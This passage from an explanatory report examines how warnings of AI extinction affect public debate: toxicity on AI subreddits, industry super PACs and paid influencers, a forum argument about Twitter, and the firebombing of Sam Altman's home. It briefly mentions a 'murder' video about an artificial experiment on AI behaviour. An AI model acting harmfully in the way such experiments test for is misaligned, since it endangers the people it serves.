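| Anti-AI (15) | 41,447 | 29.1% | 46.5% attacked supporters of AI |
| Mixed (2) | 8,896 | 24.7% | The two sides about equally |
| All polarised (21) | 64,776 | 30.0% | Mainly people |
| General (4) | 270,869 | 4.4% | 67.5% attacked AI systems and companies |

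Human annotators also labelled a sample of posts, and they considered about a quarter of those the model labelled toxic to be acceptable. But the gap between 30.0% and 4.4% is far too large for such errors to explain, and it remained after a correction for them. The differences between the pro-AI, anti-AI and mixed communities were not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that one side is ruder.

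The study also provides little evidence about warnings of extinction. Many of the polarised communities are about AI-generated art, and the only one named for AI's dangers, r/AIDangers, supplied 2.3% of the polarised posts. Zhang and colleagues didn't study X, and they stopped collecting posts almost three months before Coxon's thread. They also chose the polarised communities because people go there to take sides, so finding more insults there is to be expected and doesn't show that campaigning made anyone hostile.

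The share of toxic posts in the polarised communities rose from 24.3% in 2023 to 30.3% in 2024, then levelled off while the communities kept growing fast. In March 2025, OpenAI's new image generator set off a row over pictures in the style of the Japanese animators Studio Ghibli. The number of posts rose by 141%, but the share of toxic ones hardly changed. If warnings on X work the same way, a viral thread draws more people into the argument without making them more hostile.

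### Did campaigners provoke the industry?

The AI industry's main political organisation is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections). It started in August 2025 with about $100 million, and wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Fortune (2025) reported that it also planned to counter Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio's case for regulation. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, super PACs backed by the industry call the AI safety movement "doomers" and accuse it of holding America back and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic.

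A network called Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it went to elections. By late June 2026, groups favouring regulation had spent nearly $28 million on that year's elections, more than the $22 million spent by groups favouring fewer restrictions on the industry, according to figures cited by Fortune (2026).

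Campaigners who warn of extinction probably contributed to this backlash, because their warnings helped inspire some of the AI laws that several American states were working on by August 2025. But the industry would have had reason enough to organise over privacy, copyright and liability. Industries with a lot of money tend to organise when they expect regulation, and crypto companies did so without any warnings that their products could cause extinction. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page tracking the network's finances, notes that the network copied the crypto industry's Fairshake network and shares a strategist with it.

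Both networks concentrated on the primary of Alex Bores, a Democratic candidate for Congress in New York who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. Of the $50.7 million they spent on primaries, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing him, according to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future gained very little from the $8.2 million it spent against Bores.

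The industry did even worse in the general election in November. Leading the Future spent most of its money on safe seats. The competitive race it spent the most on was in South Carolina, where it put $4.8 million behind the Republican Darline Graham, who lost after her opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" (The Next Web's *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (2026)). Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Election results may understate the network's influence, because a legislator who watched Bores lose might quietly drop a bill.

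### Paid posts and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors. It had about $50 million in cash in August 2026 and planned to spend millions defending data centres, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes its executive director, Nathan Leamer, accusing a "huge ecosystem" of pushing "AI doomerism with zero regard for the consequences". The article also cites a *WIRED* report that an agency working for Build American AI offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat. The group spent almost half a million dollars on a "grassroots" organisation that was largely a mailing list built through paid advertising, according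 to Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement*.

Model Republic found more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to share articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. It identified at least two dozen AI campaigns from tracking links that appear to belong to Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company. This evidence is indirect, and Model Republic's publisher, The Midas Project, is a campaign group. One post did disclose that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI. Some of the articles attacked "AI doomers", but the most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI were too "woke" and that the administration was right about selling chips to China. Fighting the extinction argument seems to have been a fairly small part of the campaigns.

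In a November 2025 post on X, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by wealthy effective altruists. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces his $1 billion figure for this funding to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of AI panic, who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk and found that a few donors fund many of them. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

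Sacks is right that a small number of rich donors fund much of the movement, and campaigners do pay for videos. But the $1 billion went towards both studying and reducing the risk, including some technical research, so it was never a publicity budget. The comparison with China doesn't show that donors changed American opinion, because the two countries differ in many other ways. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and unemployment, not the dangers billionaires talk about. YouGov's polls largely support him, and if a campaign had brainwashed the country about extinction, that ought to be people's main fear about AI.

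### Does Twitter damage campaigners' thinking?

Another debate on LessWrong was about how social media affects the people who post. One participant urged everyone on the site to stay off Twitter entirely, arguing that it trains users to seek quick, repeated approval and that regular readers' thoughts become short, vague, reactive and concerned with status, like tweets. This would be especially bad for researchers working on how to control AI, because their main contribution is clear thinking.

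One commenter pointed out that few of the forum's readers do that research and that many use Twitter anyway. The commenter added that ordinary readers had long lacked an easy way to help, and that arguing for AI safety online might be a small one. The critic answered that the problem was bad habits of thinking, which would harm anyone who acquired them, rather than lost time, and that influence on Twitter was very unlikely to justify that harm.

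The most practical suggestion was to write elsewhere and use Twitter only to distribute the writing. Even the critic agreed that this was less harmful, because it avoids the rapid exchange of replies and rewards. Another participant recommended writing at length, staying polite when opponents are nasty and never letting the account become the centre of one's social life. The critic's only suggestion for people who work on policy was to use discretion.

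No one in the discussion offered evidence beyond their own experience. One person, who had blocked Twitter for more than half of the previous two years, said that when he looked up people he respected there, he often found them having poor arguments with opponents who didn't interest them. Twitter may have caused this, or he may have noticed the arguments because they annoyed him. Another participant expected to be largely immune to such effects, but most people would say that whether or not it was true. An experiment could settle some of this. It would pay a random half of a group of researchers to stay off Twitter for a few months, then have judges rate the whole group's written arguments without knowing who had stayed off.

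The evidence that campaigning damages credibility is also mostly opinion. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, told video creators that terms like "mesa-optimizers" mean nothing to the public. In a survey two years before Transformer published *The AI safety movement needs normies*, 17 AI safety experts named excessively theoretical arguments and insularity as the field's biggest mistakes. One of them, the researcher Richard Ngo, said outsiders would struggle to know how far to trust the movement's motives, because its stated aims often led it to behave as if it were deliberately pursuing power.

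More dramatic messages can also backfire. Someone who clicked on Drew Spartz's "murder" video and later learned how artificial the experiment was might trust the next warning less. Excitement about AI's progress can put people off too. A participant in another online discussion said that employees whose bosses make them use AI tools that don't work dismiss claims of rapid progress as more hype. These effects are plausible, but no study has followed people over time to see whether they stop believing campaigners who alarm them.

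### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors allege that he told security guards he wanted to burn the building down and kill everyone inside, and that he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses (ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026)). He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder.

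He had apparently read a good deal about AI extinction risk. A Substack account in his name discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that Nate Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Transformer says he also reportedly posted 34 messages over a couple of years on the public Discord server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. His username was "Butlerian Jihadist", after a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

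Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the attack on incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". At a hearing in July, Moreno-Gama's lawyer attributed it to acute psychosis and accused the district attorney of oversimplifying the case. Both explanations could be true, since a person with psychosis can fixate on whatever they have been reading. If prosecutors prove their allegations, they will show that Moreno-Gama hated AI companies, but not that he would have been harmless if he had never heard that AI might kill everyone. What is publicly known about his reading and writing involves a book, a newsletter site and a chat server, but not X.

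Police arrested two other people within 48 hours over shots fired at the same house, then released them while the investigation continued. The two reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama. Nothing reported about them suggests they feared extinction from AI, so people may have reasons to attack Altman that are unrelated to the AI safety movement.

PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack" and all violence, intimidation and harassment. Others in the movement also quickly condemned it. The people celebrating the attack on Reddit and Instagram seemed mostly to be outsiders who dislike rich technology executives, though a handful of jokes can't show how common that reaction was.

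The movement has had its own trouble with violent language. The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to walk to the labs and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI development down.

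If the extinction argument often led to violence, there should be many more attacks. The Argument's poll implies that tens of millions of voters expect AI to wipe out humanity, and almost none of them have attacked anyone. Transformer makes a similar point about climate change: decades of frightening messages have not produced the violence one might expect. But a risk of one in many millions is still serious when campaigners aim to reach many millions of people, and a single murder would do enormous harm, including to the cause. Sherman seemed to describe violence as a sensible response, which campaigners can at least avoid doing.

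### The case for speaking bluntly

Many campaigners think that staying quiet has done more damage than speaking up. The movement focused for years on elite institutions, partly because it feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. Transformer argues that this left a gap for industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals to fill. On this view, ordinary political organising makes violence less likely because it gives frightened people something useful to do. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the organised groups that take part will decide what the laws contain.

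Ladish bluntly tells strangers in bars, airports and taxis that he researches AI and thinks "we might all die", and finds that they usually want to hear more. A PauseAI volunteer who hands out leaflets estimates that a quarter to a half of passers-by are open to the extinction argument or have already heard of it. He says most of the others don't disagree, but pay much more attention when he brings up unemployment, deepfakes or military uses of AI. Neither man compared his approach with a gentler one, and people who stop to talk are probably more receptive than those who walk past.

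The commentator Anton Leicht objects to building a popular movement. He thinks the movement's main strengths are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run mass campaign could ruin both. He also expects a coalition that takes up everyone's complaints about AI to eventually stop campaigning on extinction, because moratoriums on data centres and child safety laws draw bigger crowds. Sherman replies that the movement is stuck without such allies. The protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026, which did focus on the race to build superintelligence, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

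Campaigners can be blunt in private, though both sides of this argument tend to treat bluntness and publicity as the same thing. ControlAI's advisers spoke bluntly about extinction to British politicians in private meetings, where nobody could quote them to followers and add an insult.
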